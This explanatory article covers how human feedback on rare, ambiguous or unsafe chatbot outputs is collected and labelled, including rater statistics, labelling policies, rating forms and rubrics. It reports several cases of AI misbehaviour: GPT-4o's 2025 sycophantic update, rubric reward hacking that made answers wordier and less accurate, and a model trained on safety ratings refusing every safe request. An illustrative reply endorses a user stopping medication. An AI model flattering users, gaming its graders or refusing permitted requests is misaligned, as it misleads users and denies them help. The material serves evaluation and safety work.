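# Collecting human feedback on rare, ambiguous or unsafe AI model outputs

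## Why rare, ambiguous and unsafe outputs are hard to label

Human feedback is people's recorded judgements of what an AI model has written. Companies that build chatbots use these judgements to train their models, to build filters that catch harmful text, and to find out how often a model produces bad outputs after release. The people who make the judgements are called raters, and they may be crowd workers, contractors or specialists such as psychiatrists. An item is the single reply or whole conversation that a rater judges. Raters follow a labelling policy, which is a set of written rules for what counts as unsafe and how to treat edge cases.

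Most outputs are easy to label, but the ones developers care about most are harder. Suppose a chatbot holds 1,000,000 conversations a day, and 1,000 of them contain an unsafe reply. Someone has to find those 1,000 among 999,000 harmless conversations and decide whether each is really unsafe, which requires reading some very unpleasant text.

### What a rater does

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the labeling work in some detail. About 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test helped build InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. In one task, a contractor read a user's request and ranked between four and nine replies to it. In another, the contractor rated a single reply from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it contained violent content, denigrated a protected class or gave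 harmful advice. An earlier form also asked whether the reply was "potentially harmful", but the researchers dropped that question because answering it took too much guesswork about how somebody would later use the text.

Developers use rankings like these in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow a request. Second, they collect human preferences between replies and use them to train a reward model, which takes a request and a reply and returns a score. Training adjusts the scores so that the gap between them predicts the raters' choices. If replies A and B score r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of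 2 gives about 88%. Third, the language model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the language model towards replies that score well. Because the reward model's scores replace the raters' judgments in this step, the raters' mistakes can spread to replies that no rater ever saw. RLHF is only one part of a chatbot's training today, but human feedback still plays a central role, according to Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude.

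### Three uses, three kinds of sample

A reward model learns most from comparisons whose outcome it cannot yet predict. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes the original way of finding them, in which developers train several predictors side by side and send raters the pairs on which the predictors disagree most. Under the formula above, a reward model that gives 99% to the reply the rater then picks receives a correction proportional to 1 − 0.99, or 0.01. A pair at even odds yields 0.5, fifty times as much. As Lambert points out, the preferred reply is only better than the alternatives shown, and a model can learn from a pair in which both are wrong. Preference data therefore cannot be used to measure how many of a chatbot's replies are unsafe, however much of it is collected.

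A safety classifier is a model that labels text as safe or unsafe, usually so that a company can block the text or send it for review. It has to be trained on both safe and unsafe examples, including borderline ones. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that early versions of OpenAI's moderation classifier confidently labelled the bare phrase "black women" as hateful. The training data had evidently trained it to treat mentions of a group as hateful. The team wrote templates for insulting sentences and filled in the subject with either a group of people or an object such as a blanket, so a sentence was hateful only if it insulted a group. Adding 69,000 of these examples raised the classifier's average score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, on a measure that rewards both catching hateful texts and avoiding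 false alarms.

To measure how a deployed model behaves in ordinary use, a team needs a probability sample, in which every conversation had a known, non-zero chance of selection. Hard test sets are not probability samples. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an updated GPT-5 behaved as desired in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. This does not mean that 9% of such conversations go wrong in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose test cases that were likely to draw out bad replies.

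OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) shows how much the choice of sample matters. Researchers took recent conversations from ordinary traffic, deleted the old model's last reply, had the new model write its own, and used the results to predict how often 20 kinds of bad behaviour would occur after release. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. For behaviours whose frequency changed substantially between models, the replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change and the rate after release better than a set of challenging prompts did.

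A batch of labels that is useful for training may be unsuitable for estimating how often unsafe outputs occur. Suppose the team behind the invented chatbot picks 3,000 conversations that an existing classifier flags as suspicious, and raters mark 600 of them unsafe. Those labels are good training material, but the 20% rate applies only to the conversations the classifier picked, not to the chatbot's overall traffic. A random sample of 3,000 would allow an unbiased estimate for all traffic, but would give the team only about three unsafe examples to train on.

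### Rarity

Suppose a user writes that the neighbours are broadcasting thoughts through the wall, and that the tablets only dulled the signal. The chatbot answers, "You're right about them, and you were right to stop the tablets." Almost any rater would label this reply without hesitation, but it is hard to get such a reply in front of a rater at all.

Prevalence is the share of truly unsafe items in a stated population, here 1,000 in 1,000,000, or 0.1%. Real figures are similar. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025 and found a severe potential to distort the user's grasp of reality in 0.076% of them, about 1 in 1,300. A language model rated the conversations. The researchers report over 95% agreement with human labels, but they count any answer within one step on a four-step scale as agreement, so the second digit of 0.076% is not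 very reliable. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking or intent. That figure covers what users write, and unsafe replies to those messages must be rarer still.

A random sample of 3,000 conversations from the invented chatbot contains 3 unsafe ones on average. The chance that it contains none is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. About one sample in five will contain at most one unsafe conversation, and about one in twelve will contain six or more, so two honest teams could easily report rates that differ several times over. The same arithmetic applies at any scale. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used 100,000 conversations and calculated that a failure must occur in about 0.003% of conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At that rate, their sample would also contain 3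 failures on average.

Finding unsafe replies by reading random conversations takes many hours of rater time. If a rater spends two minutes on each conversation, reading 3,000 takes 100 hours, or about 33 hours for each unsafe reply. Collecting 1,000 unsafe replies this way would take about 33,000 hours.

Rarity also magnifies small errors. A rater's sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe items that the rater marks unsafe, and the false positive rate is the share of truly safe items that the rater marks unsafe. The same terms apply to a classifier. Imagine a rater with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, which sounds respectable, let loose on a full day of the invented traffic:

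| | Truly unsafe | Truly safe | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Marked unsafe | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Marked safe | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only about one in twelve of this rater's alarms is correct, and the raw count of alarms overstates the true rate elevenfold, though a team that knows both error rates can correct for this. Overall accuracy hides the problem, because this rater is right on 99.0% of conversations, while a rater who marks everything safe without reading it is right on 99.9%. When Markov and colleagues audited their own raters, they found that agreement with the auditors could look excellent simply because so much of the material was harmless.

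### Ambiguity

Some replies are hard to judge even though they are easy to find. DICES is a public collection of 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by 123 people. In one conversation, a user argues that the Earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall. The chatbot answers kindly, talks enthusiastically about the wonders of nature, and asks whether the user has seen Mount Everest. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that Millennial raters as a group judged this change of subject unsafe, while older raters were more inclined to accept it.

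Some outputs are hard to label because they may have no ground truth, meaning a correct answer that exists independently of the raters' opinions. There is a ground truth about whether the Earth is flat, but there may be none about whether a friendly change of subject is an acceptable response to someone who believes it is. The invented chatbot's 1,000 unsafe conversations are ground truth only because the example stipulates them. A real company has no such number to consult, and the number it arrives at depends partly on its own labelling policy. If the policy counts evasive replies as unsafe, 1,000 might become 3,000 with no change in the chatbot. OpenAI warns that its published estimates may change materially as it refines its definitions.

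Ambiguity also weakens the usual check on raters. Teams mix in gold items, whose answers they have fixed in advance, to train raters or to see who is paying attention. The reply about the tablets would make a fair gold item, since a rater who calls it safe has probably not read it. The ice-wall reply would be a poor choice, because the safety experts who supplied the gold answers for DICES treated such changes of subject as safe, and Oesterling and colleagues concede that the raters who disagreed had a point. A gold answer records a decision by the people who run the project, and it is ground truth only if the question has a true answer and they chose it.

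### Content that few people may read

Suppose the chatbot continues a user's story and its reply describes the sexual abuse of a child. This reply may be no harder to find than the one about the tablets, and it is indisputably harmful, but a company cannot put text like this into an ordinary rating queue. According to OpenAI's account of its work against child sexual exploitation, only trained experts review such content, and only after a classifier has flagged possible abuse. This is sensible, but the reviewers never see what the classifier misses, so their labels cannot be used to estimate how much it misses.

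OpenAI notes that in the United States it is illegal to test a model's defences with child sexual abuse material, even if the material is simulated. In Britain, ministers will be able to designate AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as authorised testers, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. Other content is hard to label because few people have the necessary expertise. For example, only a specialist can tell whether a recipe for a pathogen would work, and a company has good reason to show it to as few specialists as possible.

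Privacy also restricts who can read harmless conversations. When OpenAI replayed traffic, it removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who allow the company to use their data to improve models. These people may discuss different things from those who refuse, so even a random sample of their conversations may not represent all traffic. Sheahan and Carroll note that companies usually cannot share private conversations with outsiders at all.

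The team also has to consider how much unsafe material one person should read. A rater who reads 200 randomly drawn conversations a day from the hypothetical chatbot sees one unsafe reply in a five-day week. If the team makes up for this rarity by adding unsafe replies until they are half the queue, the same rater sees 100 a day.

### Why raters disagree, and what averaging assumes

When several raters judge the same item they often split. Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three sources of disagreement:

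- An operational failure occurs when a rater misunderstands or misperforms the task, as when some DICES raters marked a harmless reply unsafe because the user had written something vile.
- Policy ambiguity occurs when raters can read the labelling policy in more than one way, for instance because it never specifies whether changing the subject is good enough.
- Value pluralism occurs when raters hold different views of what is harmful or good.

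These categories overlap in practice. For example, a clearer rule about changing the subject would remove an ambiguity, but whoever writes it has to take a side on whether a chatbot should contradict its users.

Most projects take a majority vote or an average instead of sorting their disagreements in this way. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tests the assumption behind this practice, that enough human judgements, suitably combined, approach the truth. If each rater is right 80% of the time and the raters err independently, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time and a majority of eleven about 99%. But the calculation requires that a right answer exists, that raters find it more often than not, and that they do not all make the same mistake. If a confusing instruction lowers each rater's accuracy on some kind of item to 40%,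 a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of eleven only 25%, so adding raters makes the label worse. Where values differ, it is not clear what "right" would mean. Jafari and colleagues note that most major papers on RLHF do not report how far their raters agreed, and their own three psychiatrists, working from a shared rubric, agreed poorly.

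## Writing the labelling policy and the rating form

Extra raters only help if they all answer the same question, so a project has to decide early whose opinion it wants. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive designs, in which raters apply a written rule whether or not they agree with it, from descriptive designs, in which they give their own view.

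### Prescriptive and descriptive labels

A team that wants a filter to enforce its policy, or wants to count violations, needs prescriptive labels. When raters disagree, either the labelling process failed or the policy is ambiguous, and the team can correct either problem. Descriptive labels show how people see a chatbot's replies, so the team should keep disagreement as a finding. These labels cost more because each item needs enough raters to estimate public opinion. If 60% of the public would call a reply unsafe, the share among five randomly chosen raters has a standard error of 22 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points takes about 96 raters.

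Röttger and colleagues gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 crowd workers. The first group was asked "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second was asked "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and given detailed guidelines. The third was asked the same question as the second but given only a one-sentence definition. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.20 in the first group, 0.78 in the second and 0.15 in the third. Asking raters to apply criteria instead of their personal feelings did not raise agreement unless they also had detailed guidelines. Earlier raters had disagreed about every one of these posts, so ordinary posts would probably cause less disagreement. The agreement in the second group shows that raters can apply the guidelines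 consistently, but they could also apply bad guidelines consistently.

The third group's form called for criteria, but its raters seem to have relied on their own feelings. Labels like these are hard to interpret. Suppose 40% of raters mark a reply unsafe under a policy that bans "inappropriate" advice. The figure doesn't measure public opinion, because the raters were trying to follow a rule, or compliance, because they had to decide for themselves what counted as inappropriate. A team that wants to measure both should ask two questions and store the answers separately.

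Descriptive questions also have to specify whether raters should give their own view of harm or estimate other people's. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) had 637 people score AI-generated images from 0 to 4, once for how harmful they found the image and once for how harmful other people would find it. About 79% of the raters gave higher average scores for other people. White raters averaged 0.70 for themselves and 1.04 for others, while Black raters averaged 1.09 and 1.23. If the form's only question is "Is this harmful?", raters have to guess which of the two judgments to give.

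### Drafting the policy

OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) says that even experienced teams struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules, which can lead to gaps in protection, inconsistent enforcement or overly broad filtering. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains how to write policies for a model that classifies text against whatever rules a developer supplies. It recommends four parts: instructions, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and does not violate the policy, and short examples from both sides of the boundary. It also advises writers to avoid words such as "generally" and "usually", and to state which rule wins when two conflict. This is good advice for policies used by human raters too, since they also struggle with vague words.

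The definition of harm should describe something a rater can see in the reply. "Gives instructions for making a weapon" does this better than the "potentially harmful" question that the InstructGPT team dropped. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), an industry safety test, divides harm into 12 categories, including violent crimes, privacy, hate and specialised advice on subjects such as health. It defines each category and gives guidance on which replies violate it.

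Categories overlap, so definitions alone are not enough. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) includes a guide for labelling the mistakes of AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as booking hotels. It gives each category a definition, a typical example, a contrasting example and a boundary rule. For example, an agent that books a hotel when the user asked it to compare hotels has exceeded its authority, while an agent that was asked to book a hotel but did not confirm the final price has skipped a necessary check. Raters work through the categories in a fixed order and stop at the first that fits. Eight further rules settle confusions that arose in a pilot.

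Even with this guide, three raters deciding whether to accept or reject 1,147 candidate examples reached a kappa of only 0.54. They disagreed on 331, and the researchers kept only examples that all three had accepted. This produces a clean test set, but a team still drafting its policy should read the 331 disputed examples first, because they are the most likely to reveal gaps in the policy.

Severity levels help a team decide what to do with an item, so each level needs an action attached. OpenAI's sample policy on spam has four levels, running from legitimate messages to phishing and fraud, and reviewers escalate anything at the highest level. The second level is "medium confidence" and the highest is "maximum severity", so the scale mixes confidence with severity. A rater who is certain that a message is mildly annoying and a rater who half suspects fraud could both choose a middle level.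 It is better to record the two separately. The sample policy also has reviewers lower the severity by one level when a case is unclear. This may be tolerable for spam, but most teams would want reviewers to raise the severity when a reply about suicide is unclear.

The policy must also specify whether raters judge the user's message or the chatbot's reply. AILUMINATE, a test from the MLCommons association, classifies only the reply, so a refusal to explain bomb-making passes. Raters may still need the message to understand the reply. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* describes a method that psychiatric experts working with the association developed for the suicide and self-harm category. The label on a reply depends on how strongly the user's message suggests suicidal thinking.

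Raters also find it hard to ignore the prompt when they are supposed to. The instructions in the image study asked raters to judge the image, yet one commented that the image was not harmful "but the prompt definitely is". Collecting two labels lets raters record this reaction. Under OpenAI's spam policy, "Write a sales blast message with 10 links" counts as harmless text but a violating request.

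Unnecessary refusals also need a rule. In a pilot evaluation by the US standards agency, NIST (2025), a chatbot violated its guardrails if it released prohibited content or withheld permitted content. A developer cannot tell from a single count of both violations whether to make the chatbot stricter or more forthcoming.

### One clause, two revisions

Suppose the team behind the invented chatbot starts with this clause:

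*Version 1. A reply is unsafe if it generally encourages users to stop taking medicine.*

The team tries it on four replies. The first is the reply from earlier, "you were right to stop the tablets", and raters split on it because the user had already stopped. The clause also catches a reply that tells a user with a swelling throat to take no more of a new drug and call an ambulance. The team rewrites it:

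*Version 2. A reply is unsafe if it recommends or approves of stopping, skipping or changing the dose of a prescribed medicine, including after the user has done so.*

This settles the first reply, but the emergency advice still counts as unsafe. Raters also disagree about hints, and about a short story in which a character flushes her pills. The next version deals with these cases and gives reasons, so that raters can extend the rule to cases that nobody foresaw:

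*Version 3. A reply is unsafe if it recommends, approves of or makes attractive the stopping, skipping or changing of a medicine prescribed to the user, including after the fact. Telling a user with signs of a severe reaction to stop and get emergency help is safe, because delay could kill. Fiction and quotation are safe, because they are not advice, unless the user has linked them to their own treatment.*

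| Reply | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You were right to stop the tablets." | Raters split | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| "Lots of people feel more alive without them." | Raters split | Raters split | Unsafe |
| "Take no more of it and call an ambulance." | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |
| A character in a story flushes her pills | Raters split | Raters split | Safe |

The third version still has a gap. If a user says they have stopped taking their tablets and the chatbot only asks how their day is going, the reply is safe under the clause, though some psychiatrists would object. The team has to decide whether ignoring the user's statement makes a reply unsafe. Until it does, raters need a way to send such replies to whoever is responsible for the policy.

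Every label should record the version of the policy used, so that a change in the policy isn't mistaken for a change in the chatbot. Suppose raters check 600 replies about medicines each month. They mark 40 unsafe in March under version 1 and 60 unsafe in April under version 3, an increase of 50%. When they relabel the March replies under version 3, they mark 55 unsafe. The new wording therefore accounts for 15 of the 20 extra cases, and the other 5 could easily be chance. OpenAI suggests running a revised policy through its classifier before introducing it, which gives an easy preview of the labels that will change.

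### Choosing a form of answer

The user who stopped the tablets might receive reply A, "You were right to stop", or reply B, "You were right to stop, but do mention it to your doctor." Both are unsafe under version 3, although B is less bad.

With a binary form, raters mark both replies unsafe. That is enough to count violations, but it doesn't record the difference between the replies. A graded scale does, if each point has a written description. Without these descriptions, a 3 from a strict rater may mean the same as a 4 from a lenient one.

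A pairwise comparison records which reply raters preferred, but not whether that reply is safe. A team that compares replies for training should therefore add a yes-or-no safety question about each one.

If raters use a slider to give the probability that an item is unsafe, the form has to define "unsafe". Otherwise a rater might use 60% to mean "probably a violation", "moderately harmful" or "most people would object". One workable wording is "How likely is it that the policy team would call this reply unsafe?" The team can then set its own threshold for flagging replies. If missing an unsafe reply is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it should flag anything above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. This threshold depends on the ratings being accurate, so the team has to check that about one in ten of the items rated 10% really are unsafe. Asking for probabilities may also affect how many rare cases raters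 miss.

An "unsure" option stops raters from guessing, but the team must decide beforehand how to treat those answers. When raters in the NIST pilot were asked about guardrail violations, they gave 185 yeses, 445 noes and 111 answers of "unable to determine". The violation rate is 29% if the analyst discards the undetermined answers, 25% if they count as noes and 40% if they count as yeses. NIST also gives a calibrated tally of 49 yeses, 218 noes and no undetermined answers, for a violation rate of 18%. Wang and colleagues left "unsure" answers out of their analysis of the image scores. Asking raters why they are unsure is more useful. If context is missing, the team can show more of the conversation, and if the policy does not cover the case, the policy's owner should see it. A rater who lacks the expertise can pass the item to a specialist.

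### The same raters in two formats

*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), a paper from the CoMeDi workshop on annotation disagreement, tested whether ratings and comparisons produce the same label, as teams sometimes assume. Dsouza and Kovatchev took 720 requests from a public Anthropic dataset, each with two replies, and recruited 33 graduate students to judge them, with two students per request. In one format, the students scored each reply from 1 to 5 for quality. In the other, they saw both replies, picked the better one or neither, and marked how large the difference was. The same students did both tasks on the same items, at different times and in a different order.

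Neither format produced clearly better agreement. Weighted kappa, which counts large differences more heavily, was 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for comparisons. But when the researchers converted each student's two scores into a preference, it matched the same student's direct choice only 60% of the time. Two different students who compared the replies side by side matched 59% of the time. Switching formats therefore changed the answers about as much as switching raters did. Most of the mismatches involved a "no preference" answer, and reversals made up about 12% of cases.

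Raters also disagreed about different items in the two formats. The researchers called an item ambiguous if its two raters were at least three points apart, which happened for about 10% of scores and 13% of comparisons. The overlap between the two ambiguous sets was 0.25, where 0 means no items in common and 1 means identical sets. Pooling the answers from both formats did not improve overall agreement.

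Dsouza and Kovatchev then replaced the students with language models and measured each model's preference by how predictable the reply was to it. Most pairs of models agreed closely, with kappa above 0.8, but the items they disagreed on had almost nothing in common with the items the students disagreed on. All the models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the much larger models available now.

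The researchers deliberately left "quality" undefined, so a student could have weighed accuracy in one task and politeness in the other. A strict policy might narrow the gap. They also did not have students repeat a task in the same format, so some of the 40% mismatch may be ordinary inconsistency. Even so, a team should not switch formats halfway through a project and treat the labels as one dataset, or permanently remove "ambiguous" items after trying them in only one format.

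### A harm that no question covered

A good rating format cannot reveal a problem that none of the form's questions cover. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered and agreed with users too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

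OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but none of its release tests measured it. The tests it did run had good results, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test and trial results and released it, which it later called the wrong decision.

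The training had a similar weakness. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. A thumbs-up records that a user liked a reply, and people often like being told they are right. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier that week, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

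Accounts differ on what the testers noticed. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Three said that, before the release, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Four said that users in the trial were more likely to come back to this version every day.

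If the newspaper's account is right, some staff had identified the problem by name. A question such as "Does the reply endorse a claim or plan that it should have challenged?" would have given them a number to compare with the trial results. The decision might still have been the same, because OpenAI also had no rule that let such a finding stop a release. The company has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to block releases over bad behaviour even when the evidence is qualitative.

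A comment box can help a team discover which questions are missing from the form. The image study's form had tick boxes for violence, sexual content and stereotypes. In the comments, raters also described distorted faces as disturbing, although the instructions never mentioned image quality. However, raters commented on only about 17% of the images they judged, and a third of raters never commented. A team can learn about a problem from comments, but to measure how common it is, the team needs a question that every rater answers.

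## Breaking a judgement into smaller questions

A rater deciding whether a reply is "unsafe" must keep the whole labelling policy in mind, work out which parts apply and weigh them against each other. Teams can simplify this job in two ways. They can split the criterion, so that the rater answers several narrow questions about one reply, such as "Does it approve of stopping a prescribed medicine?" They can also split a long output, so that raters judge each part and then use those judgements to assess the whole. Either way, the team has to combine the answers, and small errors in them can add up to a large error in the result.

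### Sparrow's 23 rules

The best-documented early example of splitting the criterion is Sparrow, a question-answering chatbot that DeepMind built in 2022. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) describe writing 23 rules for it, such as "Do not offer financial advice" and "Do not make statements which are threatening". They took the harm rules from existing research and legal advice because their starting model rarely said anything harmful unless a user provoked it. Each rule was short and made sense on its own, since raters worked with a different rule in each conversation.

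A rater saw one rule, tried to talk the chatbot Sparrow into breaking it, and then recorded whether it did. In a separate task, raters picked the best of several replies. The researchers trained different reward models on the two kinds of data. The rule model takes a conversation and the text of a rule, and estimates the probability that the chatbot broke that rule at any point. Because the rule is part of the input, one model can check all 23 rules. During training, Sparrow's reward for a reply combined the preference score with the average of the rule scores.

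Sparrow could also search the web and show raters a passage of up to 500 characters beside its reply. Raters then judged separately whether the reply was plausible and whether the passage supported it. For the best version, they said yes to both for 78% of the replies that came with evidence. The passage saves raters from researching every claim, but it can support a false claim. In a small separate check, the researchers judged 82% of Sparrow's factual replies true or mostly true, compared with 63% for a baseline that could not search.

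Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of the probing conversations. Like other results from deliberately hard tests, this rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. It also covers only 18 of the 23 rules and leaves out violations of rules that the rater wasn't targeting. Training reduced violations of most rules, but it did not help with stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, or medical and legal advice. The researchers suspect this is partly because they collected less data on these rules to protect raters' well-being. Many of the raters who picked the best replies had also never worked with the rules, so they may have picked replies that broke them.

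### One general rule or many specific ones

Glaese and colleagues also tested whether the specific rules were useful. Raters held 1,078 conversations with the starting model. In about half, they tried to make it break one specific rule. In the rest, they tried to make it break a general rule against statements "that could be considered harmful", with the specific rules listed as examples. Other raters then judged the conversations against every rule.

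Raters who targeted a specific rule were more likely to produce a violation of it. Those working from the general rule seldom thought of some harms, such as financial advice, even though the instructions listed them. Raters also agreed more when they judged specific rules. Krippendorff's alpha, which is read like kappa, was 0.53 for whether a conversation broke any specific harm rule and 0.37 for whether it broke the general one.

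The specific rules also helped the classifier. A model that checked each rule separately ranked a violating conversation above a clean one 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a model trained only to detect whether any rule was broken. With half the training data, the figures were 81% and 69%. This gap matters most where unsafe examples are scarce, though the test set had only about 160 conversations.

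However, at least 19 (about 3%) of 566 conversations that targeted the general rule contained harms that no specific rule covered. A team that asked only the specific questions would have missed all of these harms.

Specific rules also take more rater time. To avoid fatigue, each rater in this experiment judged at most five rules per conversation. Getting two ratings on each of 23 rules therefore takes ten rater assignments per conversation, so the researchers did not usually check every rule.

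### From rules to rubrics

OpenAI then had a language model answer the narrow questions. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) was partly a response to gaps in the instructions for human raters. For example, some raters ranking replies about self-harm favoured those that gave a US hotline number, which is no use to someone in another country.

The researchers wrote true-or-false statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology", "refuses" and "is judgmental". A language model estimated the probability that each was true, and rules sorted replies into five classes, from ideal to disallowed. The researchers calculated the probability of each class by multiplying the probabilities of the relevant statements, then rescaled the results so that the classes summed to 100%. Suppose an ideal reply refuses, apologises and does not judge the user.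 If the model gives 90% for "refuses", 80% for "apologises" and 10% for "is judgmental", the product is 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.1), or about 0.65, before rescaling. The researchers then added a weighted sum of the statement and class probabilities to an ordinary reward model's score, with the weights fitted so that replies the rules ranked higher would receive higher totals.

This took only 518 hand-labelled replies, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions. The size of the grader mattered a great deal: the largest was right about 94% of the statements on average, and the smallest about 44%. Human evaluators then compared three chatbots:

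| Training | Replies without unsafe content | Safe requests answered | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

Training on the human safety ratings gave a worse combined score than using no safety data, but this was not a fair test of human raters. In their instructions, the researchers had not asked for enough low-rated examples of needless refusals, and the first model trained on the ratings refused every safe request in the test. The researchers patched the data before making the comparison. The evaluators were members of the research team, although they did not know which model had written each reply.

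HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of health advice, has a separate rubric, or set of scoring criteria, for each conversation. *Medmarks* (2026) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion carries positive or negative points, so a reply can gain points for urging a user to call an ambulance and lose them for giving a wrong dose.

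OpenAI's GPT-4.1 marks the replies. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the model's marks matched those of physicians about as well as physicians' marks matched each other. That check used 60,896 physician grades on 29,511 replies, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026). But it covered 34 criteria that recur across many conversations, so it is weaker evidence about the thousands of criteria that physicians each wrote for a single conversation.

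Developers now use rubrics to train models as well as to test them. Reinforcement learning works well in mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes how rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks without such a check. A language model scores the chatbot's answer on each criterion, a formula turns the scores into a reward, and training adjusts the chatbot to increase that reward.

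### What happens when the answers are combined

Suppose the team behind the invented chatbot adopts 23 rules and counts a reply as unsafe if it breaks any of them. The team checks each rule separately, and each check wrongly flags 1% of clean replies. If these errors are independent, a clean reply has a 79% chance (0.99 to the power of 23) of passing every check, so the team wrongly flags 21% of clean replies. If it checks one reply from each of the 999,000 harmless conversations, it gets about 206,000 false alarms a day. To reduce the overall false positive rate to 1%, each check would have to wrongly flag only about 1 in 2,300 clean replies.

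Errors also build up when a verdict depends on several steps. To apply the final version of the medicine clause, a rater has to decide whether the reply concerns a medicine prescribed to the user, whether it encourages a change, whether the user shows signs of a severe reaction, whether the text is fiction or quotation, and whether the user has linked it to their own treatment. If a team splits the first step into "Is it a medicine?" and "Is it the user's?", there are six steps. A rater who is right 95% of the time at each step gets all six right about 74% of the time (0.95^6). The final label will be right somewhat more often, because some mistakes don't change it.

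These figures assume independent errors, which is rarely realistic. A rater who mistakes the user's vile message for the chatbot's reply may get ten questions wrong at once. The table shows how much this matters:

| Outcome | Errors never coincide | Errors are independent | Errors always coincide |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At least one of 23 checks flags a clean reply | 23% | 21% | 1% |
| All six steps are right | 70% | 74% | 95% |
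| Two checks both flag a clean reply | 0% | 0.01% | 1% |

Errors that coincide do less damage than independent errors in the first two rows, because they fall on fewer replies, but more damage in the third. A team that waits for two checks to agree before raising an alarm expects about 100 false alarms among the 999,000 clean replies if the errors are independent, but 9,990 if both checks make the same mistakes. The team can find out which case applies by running the complete form on replies it knows to be clean and counting the false alarms.

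Asking questions together can make the answers more alike. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) had two language models judge whether replies followed instructions. They measured agreement with human experts using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put replies in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. When GPT-4o answered each yes-or-no question in a separate request, the correlation was 0.46. When it answered all the questions in one request, the correlation fell to 0.17 because the model was heavily biased towards "yes". The drop was almost the same for the other model, Llama 3.1. Both models are old, and the effect was smaller for essays, but using separate requests is an easy precaution.

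### Whether the parts cover the whole

A rubric can be accurate on every criterion and still miss what makes a reply bad. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on medical questions, with a capable AI grader marking its answers against rubrics. Three leading models from different companies then compared its answers from before and after training. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when not given it.

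The judges without the rubric found that training had made answers more complete, by about one point on a seven-point scale, but also less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. Criteria that credit an answer for containing something carried 90% of the rubrics' weight, and criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried only 9%. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. All the judges were AI models, and the study does not prove that the imbalance caused the decline. But longer answers did tend to satisfy more of the "contains" criteria, and incorrect claims became more common as training went on.

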